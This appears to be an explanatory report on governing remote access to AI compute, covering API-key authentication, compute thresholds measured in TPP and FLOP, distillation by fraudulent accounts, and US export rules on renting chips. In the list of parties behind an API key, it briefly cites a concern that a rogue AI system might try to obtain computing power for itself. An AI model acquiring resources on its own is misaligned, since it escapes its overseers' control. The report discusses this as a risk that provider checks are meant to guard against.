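# Frontier-scale remote access to AI compute: setting thresholds and verifying who is behind an API key

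## Renting chips, calling a model, and what an API key proves

Remote access to AI compute means using AI chips or AI models over a network, without receiving the hardware or the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The customer sends data or instructions, and the provider's machines do the work and send back the results. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, attribute this practice to AI needing so much computing that most developers cannot practically build and run their own data centres.

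Remote access leaves gaps in export controls and in developers' control over their models. Banning the sale of a chip to a company does not stop the company from using one in another country. Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, anyone with a working account can still use the model. Governments and providers have therefore begun to treat very large or very risky access differently from ordinary access, which requires them to decide how much access counts as large and to identify who is using it.

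A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers such as 16-bit floats, a common computer format for numbers with a fractional part. Total FLOP measures the size of a whole computation, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the machine. Training is the computation in which a model learns from data, as when a spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, as when the filter judges a new message. The account holder is the party that signed up with the provider, and the end user is the party that sends the requests or receives the results. These can be different people, as when a parent signs up for a phone contract and a teenager makes the calls.

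### Three kinds of remote access

In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent computing capacity and run their own software on it. A start-up might reserve 1,000 AI chips for thirty days, load its own code and data, and run anything the provider's terms allow. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what compute providers could do for regulators, sorts the records such a provider can hold and examines how easily a customer could falsify each kind.

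| Record | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Barely or not at all |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
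| Code, data, training settings | No, by design | The provider cannot normally inspect it |

The bill is the hardest of these to fake, and it is useful because multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours rented gives the most computation the customer could have done. If each of the start-up's 1,000 chips can perform 10^15 operations a second, thirty days come to about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Actual use will be lower, because chips sit idle some of the time and never run at full speed for long. The same total could have come from one big training run, twenty small ones, or inference for a chatbot.

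Providers can make an educated guess at what a customer is using chips for. The study expected a frontier training run in 2024 to involve tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, with characteristic traffic between them and little to or from the internet. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, researchers had already built classifiers that told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, and a job that a customer was trying to disguise would be harder to classify. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent company to a regulator. Egan and Heim add that providers can ask customers what the chips are for but have trouble checking the answer. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible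 for them to look at the customer's data.

With a managed training service, the customer decides how to train a model and the provider handles the computation. Customers of Thinking Machines' *Tinker* write a short program on an ordinary computer, choosing the data and the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are). The company runs the training on its own GPUs, the chips that do much of the world's AI work. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* lists the main calls such a program makes. The first sends a batch of data, which the provider's GPUs use to work out how the weights should change, and the next applies the change. Others generate text from the current model, or save and reload progress. The weights belong to an adapter, a small add-on to a base model. Training an existing model further is called fine-tuning.

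Unlike a company that only rents out chips, this provider handles the training examples, the choice of base model, the number of updates and the sample outputs. The rest of the program stays on the customer's machine. The provider can't tell from a batch of text whether the customer wrote it, bought it or copied it from a rival's model, and it knows what the finished model is for only from what the customer says.

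The third kind, a model API, is an interface through which software sends requests to a model that its provider runs. This gives the customer the least control and the provider the most to inspect, since every prompt and output passes through the provider's machines. The provider counts prompts and outputs in tokens, the fragments of text by which it bills, but does not necessarily keep them. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default holds abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can choose to have nothing retained. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction alone. In August 2026, OpenAI began previewing a system meant to address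 this limitation. Anthropic had instead required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

However long the provider keeps the text, it does not see how an answer is used after sending it, and it often does not know who asked. A company that sells a model API may also rent its chips from a cloud provider, which then sees one customer with a large bill but not the people using the model.

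### One request, from the website to the authorisation check

Suppose a travel company offers an assistant that plans holidays. Someone at the company opened an account with a model provider, entered payment details and created an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify which account to authorise and charge for a request. The developers stored the key on the company's server.

When a traveller types a question into the website, the company's server sends the provider a request containing the question, the name of the model, and a line with the word "Bearer" followed by the key. The provider checks that it issued the key and has not revoked it. It also looks up the organisation and project the key belongs to, and checks that the project may use the model and has some allowance left. If these checks pass, the provider runs the model and adds the usage to the account. According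 to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the information returned with the response includes the organisation associated with the request, a unique ID for the request, and the number of requests and tokens remaining under the current limits.

All of that concerns only the account. The provider did not check who the traveller was or whether the server sending the request belonged to the travel company. Some providers do let the owner restrict a key to certain internet addresses or a particular app, which limits where a copied key will work.

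*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for credentials labelled "Bearer", defines a bearer token as one that any party holding it can use without proving that it has a cryptographic key, much as a cloakroom attendant hands a coat to whoever has the ticket. According to Google Cloud's *Why and when to use API keys*, an API key identifies the project making the call but cannot identify individual users or the people who created the project, and a stolen key keeps working indefinitely unless the owner revokes or regenerates it. At OpenAI a revocation takes effect within seconds, but somebody has to notice the theft first.

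A valid key therefore proves that the sender has a copy of a string that belongs to an account in good standing. Several quite different parties may be holding the copy or sending requests through it:

- An employee, or the colleague at the next desk. In Stanford University's *AI API Gateway FAQs*, which cover a campus service that sits between staff and the companies selling the models, the university explains that it issues each key to one requester. That person may share it with anyone they think should have it, and anyone who has it can run up charges.
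- The customers of an application, like the traveller. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that applications attach a "safety identifier" to each request, made by scrambling the user's name or email address, so that OpenAI can tell one user from another without learning who they are. It does not require this. Since the application makes up the identifier, the identifier is only as good as the application's care and honesty.
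- The customers of a reseller, whom the model provider may never have heard of. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the traffic of very different clients.
- An automated agent, meaning software that decides for itself when to call the model. A person may have set it going days earlier. Egan and Heim also raise the case, for rented chips, of a rogue AI system trying to obtain computing power for itself, and want providers to make sure that a legitimate legal entity stands behind each customer.
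- A thief. The charges go to the victim's account, and so does the blame, at least until someone looks closely at the logs.

Chip rental has a similar problem because a customer can sublet the chips. Even a sound identity check on the account holder may leave the end user unknown.

### Three aims, and why one check will not serve them all

How much that ignorance matters depends on what the check is for. The most familiar purpose is export control. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts shipments of advanced chips to China and certain other countries, but for years it did not restrict remote use. It concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS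 (2026) has since changed its position, with the aim of preventing anyone from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. For this purpose, the relevant facts are who ultimately controls the customer and how much computing the customer gets. The new rule depends on both, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

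Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argued that a handful of advanced chips would be unlikely to give a Chinese entity anything it could not already get at home. They wanted a high threshold, and they thought rented chips were easier to govern than exported ones because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exported chip cannot be recalled. This argument depends on the provider knowing its customer, so they proposed identity checks.

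Preventing dangerous use of capable models is a different aim. Someone who wants help with a pathogen, or with breaking into a hospital's network, may need only a few good answers, so a threshold set by volume would miss them. Egan and Heim acknowledge that the high compute threshold in their own proposal would also miss some specialised models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons but need little computing. The location of the account holder's headquarters is not much help either, since a respectable university can have one dangerous student. The checks relevant to this aim look at the content of requests and at the individual end user. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company responds to a high-confidence violation by blocking the safety identifier attached to the request. The application must then keep the blocked person from opening a new account with it, and an organisation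 whose users repeatedly violate the rules can lose its access altogether.

The third aim is to stop outsiders from distilling a model without permission, which means training another model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is often legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. When outsiders do it without permission, the individual requests and accounts may not look suspicious. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic is both the injured party and a competitor, and it made the attributions itself, though it reports that industry partners corroborated some of them.

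Taken at face value, these figures make it hard to set a simple usage threshold. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which one working programmer might well produce. The three campaigns ranged from about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek to more than 13 million for MiniMax, so a limit of a million exchanges would have missed the smallest even if Anthropic had known from the start which accounts belonged together. The prompts resembled office work; a typical one asked the model to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic found the pattern because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, some of those accounts also shared payment methods.

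## Choosing a unit of measurement for remote access

A rule that treats large customers differently needs a threshold, measured in some unit. For rented chips, the five realistic units are the number of chips, their combined speed (aggregate TPP), the hours of use (chip-hours), the total computation (cumulative FLOP) and the money spent. A cloud provider can calculate each of them, at least roughly, from records it already keeps.

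A check cannot stop a training run that has already finished. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes what a customer has to declare before a job can start: the number of machines, the type of chips, and how long they are needed. The provider needs these facts to reserve the equipment. It can measure power draw and network traffic only once the job is running.

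| Unit | Known before access begins? | On the bill? | How fast a fixed line dates | What it misclassifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Yes | Yes | Very fast, since each generation of chip does several times more | Treats old and new chips alike; ignores duration |
| Aggregate TPP | Yes, from chip type and count | One multiplication away | With the growth of the frontier, but not with each new chip | Treats an hour and a year alike; ignores memory and networking |
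| Chip-hours | For reservations; not for pay-as-you-go | Yes | Very fast, like chip count | Counts idle chips; treats old and new chips alike |
| Cumulative FLOP | Only as a ceiling | Only as a ceiling | With the frontier, and again with better algorithms | Makes many small jobs look like one big one |
| Spending | Where the customer commits to a sum | Yes | More slowly, though falling prices loosen it | Counts discounts, storage and ordinary processors |

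Spending can be measured without an engineer's help, but two customers with the same bill may have received very different amounts of computing, depending on their discounts and what else they bought. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, compared two Chinese developers' research budgets with the cost of their final training runs, it had to make several assumptions to convert FLOP into dollars.

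Thresholds set in dollars do go out of date more slowly than thresholds set in FLOP. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to estimate that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. Over the same period, the largest known run grew about 25-fold in FLOP.

An account's total spending or FLOP indicates the size of a company better than the size of any model it trains. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. Assuming an Nvidia H100 AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $175 million. Anthropic's spending that quarter would cover more than fifty such runs, but presumably most of it went on serving customers and on experiments.

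### How TPP works

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip speed in US export controls. BIS (2023) rewrote its entry for advanced chips, known as 3A090, after a commenter complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the earlier version. The agency disagreed, but simplified the calculation anyway. The definition of TPP stands in a technical note to that entry, and for a single chip it comes to this:

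TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Three conventions affect the answer. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip supports several number formats, the format with the highest product sets its TPP. The speed to use is the "dense" one, which is often half the advertised speed, because chipmakers tend to quote the speed a chip reaches only when half the numbers it multiplies are zeros.

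The H100 performs about 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989.4 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,830. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same. The measure multiplies by bit length so that, on a chip like this one, the result does not depend on which format the customer picks.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. Getting from there to a quantity of computation means taking the bit length back out and allowing for time:

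Cumulative FLOP = (TPP ÷ bit length) × 10^12 × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. Large, well-run training jobs tend to reach around 40%, and the chips spend the rest of the time waiting for data or one another.

### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

The November 2026 BIS rule on remote access sets its threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Morrison Foerster explain that this total is counted at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, so at 16-bit precision these chips can perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations a year.

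In 2023, Heim and Egan supported 10^26 operations as a first definition of a training run large enough to warrant checks on the customer. At 40% utilization, a customer with exactly 12,000,000 TPP would need more than ten years to reach that total using 16-bit numbers, or a little over five years using 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. Even at full utilization, it would take more than four years at 16 bits and about two at 8 bits.

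It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and its successor, Rubin, performs about 4,000 trillion.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at 12,000,000 TPP | FLOP a year at 16 bits | FLOP a year at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,830 | 758 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
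| Rubin | about 140,000 | 86 | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

The conversion formula can mislead for the Rubin row. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov points out that Rubin runs 4.4 times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while older chips ran only twice as fast. Rubin's TPP therefore comes from a low-precision format, and dividing it by 16 gives more than twice the 16-bit computing that the chips can deliver. The safe procedure is to look up the chip's speed in the format the customer will use, and to assume 8 bits if the customer won't say.

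Nvidia also quotes a speed of 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference on Rubin. If BIS accepted that figure as the peak, the chip's TPP would be 200,000 and the threshold would be 60 chips. A rule based on TPP needs a published list of chips and their values, or two honest providers may calculate different totals for the same chips.

TPP also leaves out time. An hour at 12,000,000 TPP comes to about 10^21 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 run, yet it crosses the threshold just as a year's rental would. A customer could stay slightly below the threshold for five years without ever crossing it. Adding a minimum duration would exclude brief bursts but give evaders a second limit to stay under. Splitting the work between accounts or providers is a separate problem that affects all of these units.

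### Measured against the largest training runs

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database, as charted by Our World in Data, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The previous record was about 5 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4. A customer with access to 12,000,000 TPP would need about a century to match GPT-6 Astra's training compute at 16 bits, or half a century at 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold.

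Seferis and Fist put the typical length of a frontier training run at about 100 days. To perform 9.4 × 10^26 operations in that time, at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 275,000 H100s, roughly 360 times the BIS line. Performing 10^26 operations in the same time would take about 29,000 H100s, nearly 40 times the line.

A more patient customer, though, could use 758 chips to train a model on roughly the scale of GPT-4, the best model of 2023, in 18 months. Seferis and Fist assume that no developer would spend much longer than that training a model, since the field would have moved on. Over 18 months, the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP yields about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits and 2.8 × 10^25 at 8 bits. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

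That is tiny compared with the capacity of the biggest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in just over four days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, made the same point using GPT-4-scale training runs as the unit, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 of them a month by the end of 2027.

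The line is also low by Chinese standards. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by then the world's largest data centre. If Colossus 2 is at least as big as New Carlisle, Horinger has the equivalent of at least 49,000 H100s.

On these figures, 12,000,000 TPP is not frontier-scale for training. But BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) aims to control computing power that can train *or run* advanced models, and the threshold looks much more reasonable for running them. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter (each weight it uses) to produce one token. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models have about 450 billion active parameters. With a model of that size, 758 H100s could produce about 83,000 tokens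 a second, enough for nearly 1,700 software agents each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. This assumes 10% utilisation because inference spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

TPP leaves out memory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests. Epoch's Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A unit of TPP could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the beginning, so a fixed TPP threshold became more permissive by the same factor.

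BIS has dealt with this before. In a January 2026 rule on sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, BIS (2026) set limits on both memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) and TPP (21,000). A remote-access rule aimed at inference could do the same, though the provider would then have to track two totals.

A threshold based on computing capacity also covers many customers who are nowhere near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. The rest includes many ordinary business uses, such as systems that recommend products or videos. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from its rule for this reason, so someone has to check what customers use the chips for.

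### Compute as a proxy for capability

The number of operations matters only because it is supposed to indicate what a model can do. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a cloud provider receives the order for chips months earlier and can count operations without reading the customer's code. There is no obvious alternative measure for a provider deciding whether to ask a new customer some questions.

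The evidence on how well compute predicts capability changed in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some took considerably less. McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and expected the effect to grow as AI does more of the research on algorithms. BackslashN reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

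That statement is qualified by "most," so, as Nesov observes, Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. Even so, a rule covering only runs above 10^26 would have missed several models at or near the front of the field. McCandlish blamed reliance on that threshold for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, outside the rules.

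His remedy was to lower the threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers since June 2026, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains more efficiently. At 12,000,000 TPP and 16 bits, a customer would reach 10^25 in about 13 months, or in half that time at 8 bits. If 10^25 is the right threshold for training, the BIS threshold fits it much better than it fits 10^26.

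Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), replied with his own company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it ignores the reinforcement learning that follows.

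*Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives pretraining losses and scores on an index of overall capability for several models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, well below o3, which scored 149 with a loss of 0.902.

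These comparisons count more against loss as a unit than against total FLOP. The training figures in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* are meant to include both pretraining and fine-tuning, so in principle they cover the computation that loss leaves out. But a provider may have trouble identifying that computation, because during reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems, which looks a lot like inference from outside. A rule based on training FLOP has to specify whether those attempts count.

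GPT-4.5 does count against the idea that a bigger training run means a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that OpenAI made it with a very large pretraining run and many people found it disappointing. OpenAI then stopped making each GPT about a hundred times larger than the last, which would have required around 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to that figure, so OpenAI evidently still thinks large runs are worth paying for, even after getting more out of other methods with GPT-5.

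A threshold in training FLOP does not count the computation a model does after training. Models such as o1 and o3 work through a problem at length before answering, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for more of this computation or by running many copies at once. A threshold in TPP covers this use because the chips are busy whether they are training a model or running one. People who complain, correctly, that TPP cannot distinguish training from inference tend to overlook this advantage of capacity measures.

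Scale may go on mattering even as algorithms improve, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If that is the usual pattern, someone with few chips cannot get the full benefit of a method developed by someone with many. This would slow, but not stop, the rise in what can be trained below a compute threshold. Nesov guesses that the improvements of 2026 were worth about a factor of three, so that a model on the level of Fable 5, which he thinks took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, might now take 10^26.

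The data that might settle the question are poor. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch counts as notable have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch's capability index in November 2026, is not among the seven. It is hard to tell whether this is because it was trained efficiently or because its compute figure is missing.

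When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has sometimes estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to fill in a list, but those estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because they are based on capability.

Measuring loss or capability instead also has problems. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels. A developer can also change its measured loss by organising training or formatting the test differently. Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be a riskier way to gain capability. Capability tests avoid most of these problems, but their results come too late for a provider that has to decide before the chips start running.

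Compute is a good enough measure for choosing which customers to question. But a model built with little compute may still be dangerous, so a provider should not treat compute use below the threshold as evidence about what a customer is building.

### Fixed, indexed and relative lines

A fixed threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP or 12,000,000 TPP, is the easiest to obey. A customer can calculate months ahead whether it will cross the threshold, and a court can check the arithmetic afterwards. But as training runs grow, the threshold covers more unremarkable models, and these are hard to count. Epoch AI, which projects the numbers to 2030 from publicly announced notable models, warns that for a threshold well below the frontier, the total number of published models could easily be four times its projection. Better algorithms also let strong models stay below the threshold, as most of the 2026 Claude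 models did.

An indexed threshold moves by a formula set in advance, so someone first has to decide which way it should move. To watch whoever is at the frontier, the threshold should rise with the frontier, by about five times a year. To watch everyone who can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as algorithms improve, perhaps to a third of its level each year if Nesov's guess is typical. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after two years would be 2.5 × 10^27 under the first policy and about 1.1 × 10^25 under the second, a difference of more than a factor of 200.

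Export control complicates the choice further. It is partly meant to keep a rival behind, which argues for raising the threshold over time, and partly meant to address weapons and cyberattacks, which argues for lowering it. Anthropic's move from 10^26 to 10^25 fits the case for lowering it. Leaving the TPP threshold fixed while the largest data centres grow would also fit, because the threshold would fall relative to their size.

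Although the direction is settled, the rate is uncertain. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to six a year, which compounds to a factor of 64 to 216 over three years. A TPP threshold might instead be indexed to growth in newly installed AI computing capacity, which Bogaart and colleagues put at about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, a threshold of 12,000,000 would rise to 30,000,000 after one year and 75,000,000 after two.

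A relative threshold avoids forecasting because it is tied to the largest known runs. Epoch AI uses this approach in its research, defining a frontier language model as one of the five largest by compute at the time of publication. A regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run, which would currently be 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same as the old fixed figure. When Grok 4 held the record, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^25. It would have nearly doubled since then because one company released one model and one research group estimated its size.

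A threshold set relative to the leading models moves as those models advance. That is harmless for a research group, but for a provider it means that a customer's legal position can change overnight because of somebody else's training run, based on an estimate that the developer may neither confirm nor deny. A relative threshold also drops models as they fall behind the leaders, although a model that could help with a cyberattack last year can still do so this year. It is much better suited to tracking a race than to preventing misuse.

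Heim and Egan wanted a fixed initial threshold with regular updates, which still seems the most workable arrangement for rented chips. The provider needs a definite number on the day the customer signs, and TPP supplies one. The regulator can revise that number on a published date and release the conversion to FLOP and the latest training estimates with it, so that outsiders can check the calculation. Reviews need to be at least annual because the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, and a threshold left for three years would be out of date by a factor of more than a hundred.

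## Where governments have set the line

US export law developed to control things that cross borders. A company needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to certain countries, or to let someone there download controlled software. But when a customer in Shanghai sends work over the internet to a chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip does not move. BIS decided in its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover this kind of remote use, and it treated hosted software in much the same way. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS saw no export when people abroad used software on a US server, as long as they could not download it and did not receive any code, software licence key or controlled technology.

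This left Chinese companies an easy way round the chip controls. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to buy even one H100, but not to rent thousands from a nearby data centre.

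A government can close that gap by changing the law so that remote access needs a licence, as a shipment does. Alternatively, it can leave the definition of an export alone and attach a condition to the chip that bars its delivery to data centres that will rent it to customers the government wants to exclude. Congress has considered the first approach. BIS took the second in November 2026, after the Biden administration had tried three other lines, none of which lasted.

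### Earlier attempts, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order with a reporting threshold for AI training. Developers, whether they owned their chips or rented them, had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The order also required the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models.

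Commerce proposed a reporting rule for compute providers in January 2024. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes a breakdown of the proposal by Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A provider would have had to report once it knew of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. It would have had fifteen days to tell Commerce who the customer was, how much computing the training run involved, when the run would start and end, and how the customer was protecting the model's weights. A separate part of the proposal covered verifying customers' identities.

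Fist's main complaint was that providers could not tell which training runs to report. The proposal gave only one technical figure, "at least tens of billions of parameters", and left out the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order. He thought billing records would help, since a customer with 20,000 networked H100s is obviously running a large workload, but that providers would need more information to avoid false alarms. He also wondered whether a French AI lab would want an American cloud company, often a direct competitor, tracking the models it was developing.

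Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the 10^26 reporting threshold for developers and removed the basis for making cloud providers report training runs. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

The Biden administration set its last threshold in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided the world into three tiers. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes exemptions or presumed approval for the first two and presumed denial for the third, which included China. One of the rule's exceptions let a company outside the restricted countries receive chips with a combined 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without an individual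 licence.

The Biden administration's allowance was more than twice the 12,000,000 TPP in the new rule, but it counted chips delivered to companies outside the restricted countries, while the new rule counts capacity that Chinese companies can reach over a network. The higher figure therefore does not make the Biden administration more lenient.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That month, it also warned that sending chips to a foreign cloud provider could still require a licence if the sender knew that a Chinese-headquartered customer would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morrison Foerster describe a long period of uncertainty afterwards about which parts of the unenforced rule still applied. The November 2026 rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification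 for AI model weights.

### What the new rule licenses

The new rule, section 744.24 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, regulates remote access by controlling chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives covered customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 758 H100s. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's old position on remote computing.

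The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI. BIS explains in a footnote that the term follows Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip like the H100, and the rule applies whether or not anyone uses the chip to build a system smarter than humans.

The rule covers chips in entry 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), computers in entry 4A090, and related software and technology. Unlike many US controls, it does not exempt foreign-made products that contain little American content, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a server in Taiwan.

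Suppose a data-centre operator in Norway orders 2,000 H100s and has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese games company. Those 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million, which exceeds the threshold. If the company selling the servers knows about the rental agreement, it needs a licence before it ships them.

The operator might instead buy the chips to serve Norwegian banks and make the deal with the games company a year later. The seller has then done nothing wrong, but BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the data centre's owner or operator must get the licence. This is true even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. Every operator of these chips outside the United States therefore has a reason to keep a running total of what its Chinese customers can use.

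BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so an application could succeed. The new rule restricts renting much less than the older rule restricts buying. A Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence to buy even one advanced chip, but it can rent up to 758 H100s at one data centre without a licence, and possibly as many again at another if the two are not "linked data centers".

BIS applies the restrictions based on where the customer has its headquarters, and they cover data centres "wherever located". Early coverage by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead described them as applying to data centres in countries under a US arms embargo.

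The rule probably does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so BIS has nothing to license when a chip never leaves the United States. BIS also describes its target as computing power in foreign data centres. The rule could therefore send Chinese customers to American data centres, which would be odd but perhaps not bad for Washington, because US agencies can inspect those far more easily.

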